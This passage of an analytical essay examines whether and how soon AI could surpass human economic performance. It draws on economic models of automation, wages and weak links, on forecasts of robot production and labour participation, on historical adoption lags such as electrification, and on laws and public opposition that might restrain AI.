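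Returns fall sharply, and going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold increase in intelligence adds very little. But a ceiling of six times today's output is still high, and the figure depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu take their value from studies of how easily US manufacturers replace workers with machines. They also test two other values while keeping the 30% share. The ceiling is 3.3 times current output when ρ is −1, but it effectively disappears when ρ is −0.1, rising to about 170,000 times current output.

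Physical production can also grow as people who lose mental work take physical jobs. With the baseline numbers, moving every worker into physical jobs raises physical output by only about 70%, because they must share the same equipment. This crowding is why wages in the baseline simulation first rise with automation and then fall.

The result depends on the assumption that machines can't profitably replace people in physical work. Kording and Marinescu state this assumption openly and justify it by the slow fall in robot prices. If AI also makes robots cheap, P is no longer fixed, and the ceiling rises as P grows. Multiplying both P and I by ten multiplies output by ten. A reader of their essay objects that AI could design robots and the factories to make them, and that the model ignores this possibility for no clear reason.

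In their paper, Kording and Marinescu answer this by renaming the two sectors. Whatever work machines can't do profitably becomes the "human domain", and the mathematics stays the same. The model can then still describe an economy where some human work remains, but it assumes that some does. They consider FAOL, in which none remains, unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so. Both reasons could keep people employed for a long time, but they concern what robots cost rather than what machines can do, so the model is no evidence that machines will remain unable to do physical work.

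### How long could robots take?

A fundamental barrier is no easier to defend for physical work than for thinking, because the existence proof covers hands as well as brains. Human hands are hard to copy, with their thousands of touch sensors and skin that heals. Tesla's current Optimus robot design has about 50 motors and other moving parts in each hand, according to Denain and Rivière, and such intricate machines are hard to make durable and cheap. But these are engineering problems, and software can get around some of them. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

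Robots could still remain more expensive than people if one of their parts stayed expensive no matter how many factories made it. Denain and Rivière looked for shortages and found that the world already makes plenty of most components, such as cameras, batteries and bearings. Precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, are in the shortest supply. Current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 16,000 made in 2025. Manufacturers can increase production without the ultra-clean factories that chips require.

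Building robots in large numbers would still take years. A new factory takes six to nine months in China with unlimited money, and usually more than two years in the West. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which, at the end of 2027, robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them surges. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, and at a steady 10 million robots a year, making one billion would take a century. If production instead doubled every year from 10 million in 2030, the total would pass a billion in 2036. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects a much slower change, because electricity, container shipping and other technologies that reshaped the world economy each took more than fifty years of large-scale use to do so.

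These manufacturing delays affect how soon robots replace workers, but have little effect on the dates of HLMI or FAOL, since neither test requires a billion robots. Those dates depend on when engineers first have designs for robots that can bathe a patient, fit a windshield in a customer's driveway and repair an old roof, each for less than a person charges. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, as LEAP forecasts, and such robots would then have a 90% chance of arriving by the same date, the chance of both is about 72%. Most of the 8-point difference is the chance that the robots arrive after 2100 rather than never, because nothing known about robots suggests that the remaining problems can't be solved.

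## Could people keep an economic role if AI could do every task?

Even if machines met the HLMI and FAOL tests, people might keep paid jobs, depending on prices, tastes and the supply of computing power. It is therefore consistent to expect that machines will do everything better than people by 2050 and that most adults will have jobs in 2100.

### Why hire someone who is worse at everything?

Comparative advantage can keep a person in work even when a machine is better at every task. Suppose a clinic rents an AI system that can read 100 scans or write 20 letters to patients in an hour, and does both to a higher standard than any human. Maria, who works there, can read two scans or write four letters in an hour.

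In the time it takes to write one letter, the AI could read five scans, while Maria could read only half of one. If the clinic has ten hours of machine time and 100 letters to send each day, the AI working alone spends five hours on letters and reads 500 scans in the other five. Each hour Maria spends on letters frees 12 minutes of machine time, enough for the AI to read 20 more scans, whereas she could read only two in that hour herself.

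But her wage has a ceiling. If machine time rents for $100 an hour, the 12 minutes needed to do an hour of her work cost $20. If she charged more than $20 an hour, the clinic would rent more machine time instead. The next table shows how that ceiling changes as AI improves.

| Change | Machine time that Maria's hour saves | Highest wage | Scans that wage would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | $20 | 20 |
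| Computing becomes ten times cheaper | 12 minutes | $2 | 20 |
| AI becomes ten times faster at both tasks | 1.2 minutes | $2 | 20 |
| AI becomes ten times faster at letters only | 1.2 minutes | $2 | 2 |

Her wage falls to $2 in every case, but that doesn't always mean she can buy less. When computing gets cheaper, so does everything it produces, and she can buy less only of things that stay expensive, such as land. She is much worse off if instead the AI improves at the task where its lead over her was smallest.

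If chips keep providing 30% more computing per dollar each year, a $20 wage ceiling will fall to $1 in eleven to twelve years. Comparative advantage guarantees that somebody would gain by hiring Maria at some wage, but that wage might not cover her rent.

The example also shows an ambiguity in the HLMI and FAOL tests. At $100 an hour, the AI's letters cost $5 each. If Maria earns $30 an hour, hers cost $7.50, so the AI is better and cheaper. If her pay then drops to $15, her letters cost $3.75, and on a literal reading the AI no longer passes. A forecaster should therefore compare machines with what people cost before they cut their wages to compete. Otherwise, the forecaster might conclude that AI will never surpass human performance only because people accepted lower pay.

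### Weak links

In the clinic, the AI could do everything, but many economists assume that people still do some tasks that machines can't. They study how much those tasks hold back the rest of the economy. In a 2019 model of this kind, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that these bottlenecks may limit growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully took over the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend the approach and fit it to US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

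They treat tasks as *weak links*, meaning that the scarcest task limits total output, much as physical work does in Kording and Marinescu's model. One result is *Baumol's cost disease*, in which work that hasn't become more productive takes up a growing share of spending as machines make most other things cheap.

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of spending. Output would be multiplied by

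(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>,

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Under weak links, σ is below 1.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All mental work, one-third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except the last 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

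Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3, taken from a review of studies of how easily firms swap workers for machines, though other work they cite finds values up to 0.7. The history of computers also supports a value below 1. Chips have vastly more transistors than they did in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing did so much, so cheaply, that people spent their money on other things. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives the same explanation for why households spend far less on computers and software than on restaurant meals.

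This is a good reason to expect AI to affect economic growth gradually. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes an essay in which Charles Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest boost to growth in the medium term. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

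Workers' long-run prospects depend on whether people are still needed for any weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks likely to stay human for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten class. Workers' share of income eventually rises towards 100% if machines can never do a few percent of tasks, because everything else becomes nearly free, but falls to zero if machines can do every task. Past data can't show which will happen, so Jones and Tonetti simulate both cases and an intermediate one. When they assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person follows almost the same path in all three cases for 75 years. Even good data on economic growth may therefore not help a forecaster determine, within her lifetime, whether some tasks will always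 need people.

Other researchers propose particular bottlenecks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that one is checking AI's work. If firms run more AI agents than people can supervise, much of what the agents produce will look valuable but won't be. This is already a problem. An AI judge of freelance projects accepts two to three times as many as human judges do. But checking is also a task, so a machine that met the HLMI test would do it better and more cheaply than people. The same applies to every weak link, so these models describe a world that falls short of HLMI, even if only slightly.

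### Does human work ever run out?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) contains the closest thing economics has to a formal model in which AI never surpasses human economic performance. Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a fact or reading an expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises exponentially as computing improves.

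The outcome depends on how the hardest tasks are distributed. In the *bounded* case, there is a most difficult task, and the threshold passes it on a definite date. In the *unbounded* case, there is always a harder one. With one common distribution, the share of tasks that only people can do after t years is

h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−at</sup>,

where h<sub>0</sub> is the share today and a is the rate at which machines take over what remains. This share gets ever smaller but never reaches zero, so AI that can do everything never arrives.

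With Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, h<sub>0</sub> is about 39% and a is 1% a year, so machines could do 90% of all tasks after about 137 years and 99% after about 367. The answer for this economy is therefore "never" if the test requires every task and "slow" if it requires 90%.

Korinek and Suh's bounded case, in which the brain's finite computing power limits the tasks people can do, seems more plausible than their unbounded case. Machines may need far more operations than a brain for the same task, but if people can finish it, their example gives no reason to think machines would need infinitely many. If tasks kept getting harder without limit, people would eventually fail at them too. The unbounded case makes more sense under Korinek and Suh's other reading, in which society refuses to let machines do certain jobs, because that would preserve human work even if there were no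 limit on what machines can do.

Even endless human-only work wouldn't guarantee good wages. Workers earn a premium while they are scarce, and they stop being scarce when too many of them crowd into too few remaining tasks. If K is the amount of machinery, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, labor stays scarce only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

With ten units of machinery per worker, labor stops being scarce when machines can do 91% of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do just over 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%, even though only people can do the remaining tasks.

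Investment can delay this, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages rise forever if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse if automation is faster. But this result assumes that people can build more of everything except workers. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. Labor stops being scarce after 25 years, even though there are always some tasks left that only people can do.

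### Wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the opposite assumption, that some finite amount of computing can do any valuable work, and also assumes that the world's computing grows without limit. He separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

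He finds that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to suggest that people and machines should each specialize. As its computing grows, the clinic will want more letters as well as more scans, and Maria can write only four letters an hour. The AI has to write the rest, so its cost determines what a letter is worth. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only at wages so low that using computing instead isn't worthwhile.

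If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + C),

where Q is the world's computing, C is the computing it would take to replace all human work, and A is what a unit of computing produces. Before AGI, machines made workers more productive and workers made machines more productive. Now they simply add up. Each worker earns the value of the computing she saves, and labor's share of income is C/(Q + C). As Q grows, this share goes to zero, even though wages don't.

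Labor's share could take a while to fall. With eight billion brains at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, C is about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of 10<sup>22</sup> for the world's AI computing in 2025, so if AGI had arrived then, human work would have accounted for over 99% of the total. For labor's share to fall to 1%, AI computing would have to grow about 80,000-fold, which would take ten years at threefold growth a year or 34 years at 1.4-fold growth. If AI needs less computing than a brain does for the same work, C is smaller and the fall comes sooner.

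Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced goods the old way, they would earn their old wages, so they wouldn't take jobs outside the zone for less. The argument fails if AI companies can outbid them for land or energy they need. Restrepo accepts this but expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources.

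Restrepo's conclusion is much more optimistic than Korinek and Suh's prediction of a wage collapse, but the two results are compatible. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage is the same when machines can do nothing as when they can do everything, and it is higher in between. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while Korinek and Suh describe the fall from the peak. Today's workers are somewhere between the two extremes. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian criticize Restrepo on this point in *Discussion* (2025), saying that workers may not gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the average return to labor at about 20 times what people need for subsistence, because industrial machinery made workers the scarce input. That premium has no obvious source once machines can replace workers.

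Restrepo's results depend on computing becoming abundant, which Thompson and colleagues doubt will happen quickly. They cite Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied tasks that computer vision can already do and found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Thompson and colleagues also noted in October 2025 that the best AI scored 16% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 62% for the average person, and suggested that matching people might take many orders of magnitude more computing. That example is now weaker, because GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on a later test in the same series.

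The 2025 note on Moravec's paradox changes another of Restrepo's assumptions by supposing that physical tasks need far more computing than mental ones. People could then keep essential physical jobs, and a positive share of income, for a very long time. They would keep them forever only if no amount of computing could enable machines to do those jobs, or if computing stopped growing. The slow progress of robots so far doesn't establish either condition.

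### Will new tasks appear?

A more hopeful argument starts with the history of farming. Machinery replaced most of the jobs that existed when most people worked the land, yet labor thrived. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that technology takes over old tasks but also creates new ones in which people have the advantage. If new tasks appear as quickly as machines take over old ones, people can keep their place in the economy indefinitely.

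The argument depends on people starting out better than machines at the new tasks. That was a safe assumption about a tractor, which can't learn other work, but it is much less safe for a general AI system that may learn a new job faster than people do. If people need a year to learn a new occupation and machines need a month, inventing occupations faster won't help people.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do all of these and keep track of the plan can do the new job as soon as it exists. Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model for a different reason. If every task is a weak link, adding another essential task can reduce output, so they treat most innovation as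 a better way to do something people have always done. For instance, farmers have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and with a GPS-guided tractor.

Neither reply proves that people will never again invent work at which they beat machines. If they did, and their advantage had nothing to do with being human, machines would no longer meet the HLMI test, because it covers every task. New tasks can protect workers from any machine that falls short of HLMI. Restrepo's own 2025 model leaves out such tasks by assuming that machines can learn all valuable work.

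### When customers want a person

Some customers care who does the work, not just how well they do it. Phones can beat the best chess players, but people still watch human championships. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about athletes. Audiences pay to see their struggle and achievement, so a robot that ran 100 meters in five seconds would be a different product.

This can remove the ceiling on wages. The clinic will pay Maria no more than it would cost to have a machine write the letters. But if a congregation wants a human priest, no amount of computing can replace one, so the priest's pay can rise with the congregation's income.

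Restrepo doubts that many preferences are this strong. He imagines an AI therapist that performs as well as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". These are fair questions about medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but they are less persuasive for a funeral or a love letter, which people value largely because someone took the trouble.

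Most jobs mix the two kinds of value. A patient may want a human nurse beside her, but she probably doesn't mind who updates her records. Registered nurses in the Singapore study spent little of their shifts talking with patients, so a strong preference for human company could preserve some nursing jobs even if machines took over most of the hours nurses now work.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people although machines could do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They think the preference for people may weaken in some of these jobs as machines improve. If AI judges were shown to be fairer than human ones, it might be hard to defend letting a tired and biased person decide whether a defendant goes free. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers couldn't tell them from people. The preference for human art could last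 longer, since a collector who values a painting's history wants a real person to have painted it.

Experiments on art give some support to the idea that people value work more when a human made it. When people see the same picture under different labels, they tend to rate it lower if they believe AI made it. But rating a picture doesn't require spending money. If a painter needs eight hours at $25 an hour for a portrait and a machine charges $1, a customer would have to value the human version at least $199 more to choose it. Experiments with small price differences can't show how many people would pay that much more, or whether they would keep doing so for everyday purchases.

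Even a modest preference for human work could support a lot of people in a rich economy. Workers now receive about 58% of US business income. Suppose machines multiplied total output by ten, and people spent 10% of their income on work that had to come from humans. Total pay would be about 70% higher than today, even though labor's share would be about a sixth of its current level. This assumes that people keep spending 10% as incomes grow, and that the machines' owners want human services as much as everyone else does.

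None of this would show that AI had fallen short of HLMI or FAOL, because both definitions exclude any advantage that comes from being human. Many people could still be working as priests, athletes and portrait painters decades after AI had met both.

### What economists expect by 2050

Forecasts suggest that most economists expect human work to survive very capable AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked about *labor force participation*, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which is now about 62% in the United States.

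Respondents gave one forecast that allowed for all their uncertainty and others that assumed a particular pace of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineering, and robots can assist in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

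| Group | Participation in 2050, all things considered | Participation in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 60% | 57.7% |

Even with slow AI progress, economists expect participation to fall to 59.2%, mainly because the population is aging, so much of the decline is unrelated to AI. The further drop to 55.0% is equivalent to about 11 million people.

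Doubt about rapid AI progress explains little of this. Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, but their median forecast fell by just 3.3 percentage points when they were told to assume it. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI would improve. To explain why they expected modest growth, economists most often cited slow adoption and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

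Still, the rapid scenario describes less capable AI than HLMI. AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, not all, and a robot that can assist in any factory can't necessarily run one. An economist who believes in weak links can accept the scenario and still expect people to move into the remaining work. The job forecasts fit this view. With rapid progress, economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labor force in 2025 to 57% in 2050, and blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13% to 8%. Many of the growing jobs involve physical work, human company or both, so the forecasts don't show which of these the economists think will protect workers. The economists weren't asked what would happen if machines could do everything.

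The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. Their pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario give about a one-in-seven chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the labor force. Participation also counts everyone who works or wants to, whatever they earn, so Maria would count the same as she does today if she were still writing letters for $2 an hour.

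## Could slow adoption, law or public opposition keep AI out for good?

Many economists who expect only modest growth from AI give slow adoption as a reason. Slow adoption could keep people in work for decades after machines become good enough to replace them, but it would keep AI out for good only if the delay never ended. Laws, public opposition and disasters could have a greater effect, because they can also stop AI research.

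### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for a slow transition. It also counts electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can still be important, and Narayanan compares AI's likely effects with those of the Industrial Revolution. The paper separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A laboratory can speed up invention, but diffusion depends on thousands of firms with their own clients, contracts and habits. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

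In his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that this account holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That is a large exception, since METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting a gradual path to AGI, or something close to it, over the next few decades, which would make his view a version of "slow".

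### Why firms take so long

Suppose a hospital buys software that plans care better than its nurses do. To benefit much from it, managers would have to reorganize shifts, decide who signs for medication, connect the software to old record systems and retrain staff. The hospital would have to pay for these changes up front, and most of the savings would come only once they were complete. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that executives think most companies have given workers AI tools but haven't worked out what to do next.

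Liability and trust add to the delay. A hospital's insurer might want to be 95% confident that the software causes a fatal error in fewer than one in 100,000 admissions. Even if the software never made such an error, showing this would take about 300,000 admissions, because the number needed is roughly three divided by the maximum error rate the insurer will accept. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need 15 years. A hundred such hospitals that pooled their records would need about eight weeks. Much of this delay therefore depends on how institutions share evidence, which they can change.

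Every workplace also has local knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which surgeon expects a phone call before a patient goes home. Software can learn this, but somebody has to give it access and correct its early mistakes. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that using AI still takes "a lot of detailed babysitting", and that there is little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

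Other delays are deliberate. In Mounk's interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist, points out that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

### How factories switched to electricity

Electric power is the standard example of a long delay. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until around 1920. Factory productivity then grew very fast during the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

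In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners therefore packed the machines close to the shaft, often in multistory buildings. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else as it was, which saved some fuel but changed little about the work.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and one broken belt no longer stopped a whole room. But this required new buildings and wiring, and engineers and managers who knew how to plan such a factory. An owner with a sound steam-powered mill had little reason to tear it down, and much of the change waited until old buildings and equipment wore out.

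Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, argue that similar lags were probably the main reason impressive AI had not yet raised productivity. A company that gives each clerk a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the mill with one big motor. The comparison is good evidence for a delay of decades, but factories did eventually reorganize around electricity.

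### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by the share of those that firms can profitably automate, the average saving in labor costs, and labor's share of the value those tasks produce:

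0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066.

TFP therefore rises by about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. In the same year, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a figure ten times as high. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs to the two estimates.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
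| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No single input accounts for the tenfold gap. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value each time, and the differences multiply.

Acemoglu's inputs are also old. The 23% comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, and the 27% is an average from two early experiments with AI assistants, one on writing and one on customer support. None of these studies covers agents that can work on a project for hours. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he thinks the inputs may overstate AI's effect rather than understate it, because most studies of AI and productivity use easy, well-defined tasks that don't represent the economy.

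In October 2026 he still expected AI to add only about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, according to Business Today. (GDP rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more equipment.) He estimates that AI could take over about 5% of jobs, a figure he calls "no more than a guesstimate". But in July he also signed a joint statement that AI could transform the economy rapidly and displace many workers, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*. These views are consistent if he considers rapid change possible but unlikely.

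His forecast covers only one decade. He calculates that firms will automate 4.6% of the economy's tasks in that time (20% × 23%). If they automated the same amount in every later decade, they would automate all tasks in about 217 years, so even this very slow pace would not keep AI out for good.

### What the productivity figures show

US labour productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, has risen 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to official figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

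AI's role in the faster growth is unclear. Syverson (2026) finds that it began in mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small. More people were changing jobs and starting businesses around then, which could explain why growth sped up at first without AI. But he doesn't rule out a later contribution, since by 2025 spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to show up in national investment figures. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas initially saw no effect in the national data but changed his assessment in March 2026, after the data were revised sharply upward.

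These figures are too imprecise to test Acemoglu's estimate. The government revised productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%, a correction ten times the yearly gain he predicted. The figures are more useful for testing forecasts of explosive growth, because growth that fast would be hard to miss.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the following three years, and those in the United States expected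 2.3%.

The survey ended in January 2026, before many firms had tried AI agents, but later reports are mixed too. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity, and savings goals from AI* (Moore, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm Gartner. *'The progress is real'* (Hale, November 2026) describes a report by the consultancy Deloitte in which some firms were finally earning a return but didn't know which uses of AI produced it. Few firms have gained much from AI so far, just as few had gained much from electric motors by 1900.

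### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI, so firms can start using it much sooner than factories could install electrical wiring. The share of surveyed firms that use AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% by the following winter, according to Futurism's *A Huge Survey of CEOs and Other Execs Just Found Something Damning*. However, the executives surveyed used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Firms can start using AI quickly and still take decades to reorganize around it.

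AI can spread without old firms reorganizing if new firms replace them. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger and more productive firms are especially likely to use AI. Suppose firms built around AI start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to their rivals' sales grows by 25% a year. They would have half the market in about 21 years, or in about 11 if the ratio grew by 50% a year. Replacement is faster in software or advertising than in hospitals and courts, where newcomers need licences or can't enter at all.

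AI can also do some of the reorganizing. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. The share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among organizations with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. An AI system could map a hospital's routines and propose a new schedule, though the staff would still have to accept it.

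The most important difference from electricity is that AI could help redesign workplaces around itself, which a motor couldn't do. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because although adoption that starts slowly may stay slow, we would also expect a slow start if AI speeds up adoption only once it can manage the changes.

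### Why economists and technologists still disagree

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% (AI Frontiers, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030, and an extreme one in which growth reaches 15% a year. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) notes that broadband added about one percentage point to growth in the late 1990s. It also argues that most economic studies of AI consider how much more people could produce, but few consider what needs the extra output would meet.

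More debate hasn't brought the two sides closer to agreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and ended at 2.5%, while the median AI expert stayed at 25%. Organizers then had 22 people with opposing views spend 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarize the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

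According to the essay, the arguments are weak, so people rightly keep most of their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI. Economic models don't help much, because Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive or ordinary growth depending on its assumptions.

Recent productivity figures can't settle the dispute either, because both sides expect small gains in the first few years. Firms that have already reorganized around AI would provide better evidence. If they grew no faster than their rivals for a decade, the technologists should change their minds.

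### Laws that protect jobs

Laws that reserve work for people can last a long time. New Jersey banned self-service gas stations in 1949 and kept the ban for more than seventy years. Oregon followed in 1951 and dropped its ban in 2023. These laws protected attendants' jobs, but they didn't stop engineers from making self-service pumps or drivers elsewhere from using them. Similarly, a law reserving nursing or judging for humans would delay adoption only where it applied.

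Acemoglu would restrict AI more broadly. In October 2026 he posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints them with the economist Joshua Gans's answers. Acemoglu suspects that developers are building "distorted intelligence", which is impressive but brittle and more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. According to Gans, Acemoglu's solution is to confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool.

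Gans objects that such walls would have prevented most of the ways people now use AI, and would leave experiments to a privileged few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with flawed people. Acemoglu also wants democratic institutions, not only experts, to decide AI's direction. That could bring stricter limits, but voters could later change their minds and remove them.

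Local opposition to data centers is already strong. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 US states on 3 November, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Narayanan warned in his keynote that the backlash will grow if AI researchers accept that machines will take over much of their work. But a developer refused by one town usually goes to another town, state or country. Enough refusals would delay AI by making computing scarcer and more expensive, but they can't stop it in countries that don't hold such votes.

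### Technologies that people restricted or abandoned

A restriction could prevent AI from ever surpassing people only if it stopped AI's development, not just its use. The history of a few other technologies provides some evidence about when restraint lasts.

| Technology | Restraint | How long it lasted | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning people | Bans in many countries after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep | About 30 years so far | Danger to the child, moral objections, little to gain |
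| Supersonic airliners | US ban on overland flights from 1973 | 52 years, until President Trump ordered its repeal | Noise, high fuel costs, few passengers able to pay |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 | Nearly 40 years so far | Affordable substitutes, and instruments that detect cheating |
| Gene-edited babies | Laws and scientific norms | About six years after the CRISPR editing method appeared | One researcher in China ignored them in 2018 |

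Societies have held back technologies longest when they gave up little by doing so. A country that refuses to clone people doesn't lose an industry or a war as a result, and couples who want children have other options. Airlines might have ordered more supersonic planes despite the noise if the planes had been profitable. CFCs were useful, but companies could sell substitutes.

AI differs from human cloning and civilian supersonic flight because its expected benefits are enormous and a country that gives it up may fear falling behind rivals. Bans on those technologies also didn't stop related work. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep, and air forces kept flying supersonic jets. If governments banned only the most advanced AI, better chips and methods developed for other purposes could similarly make it easier to build later.

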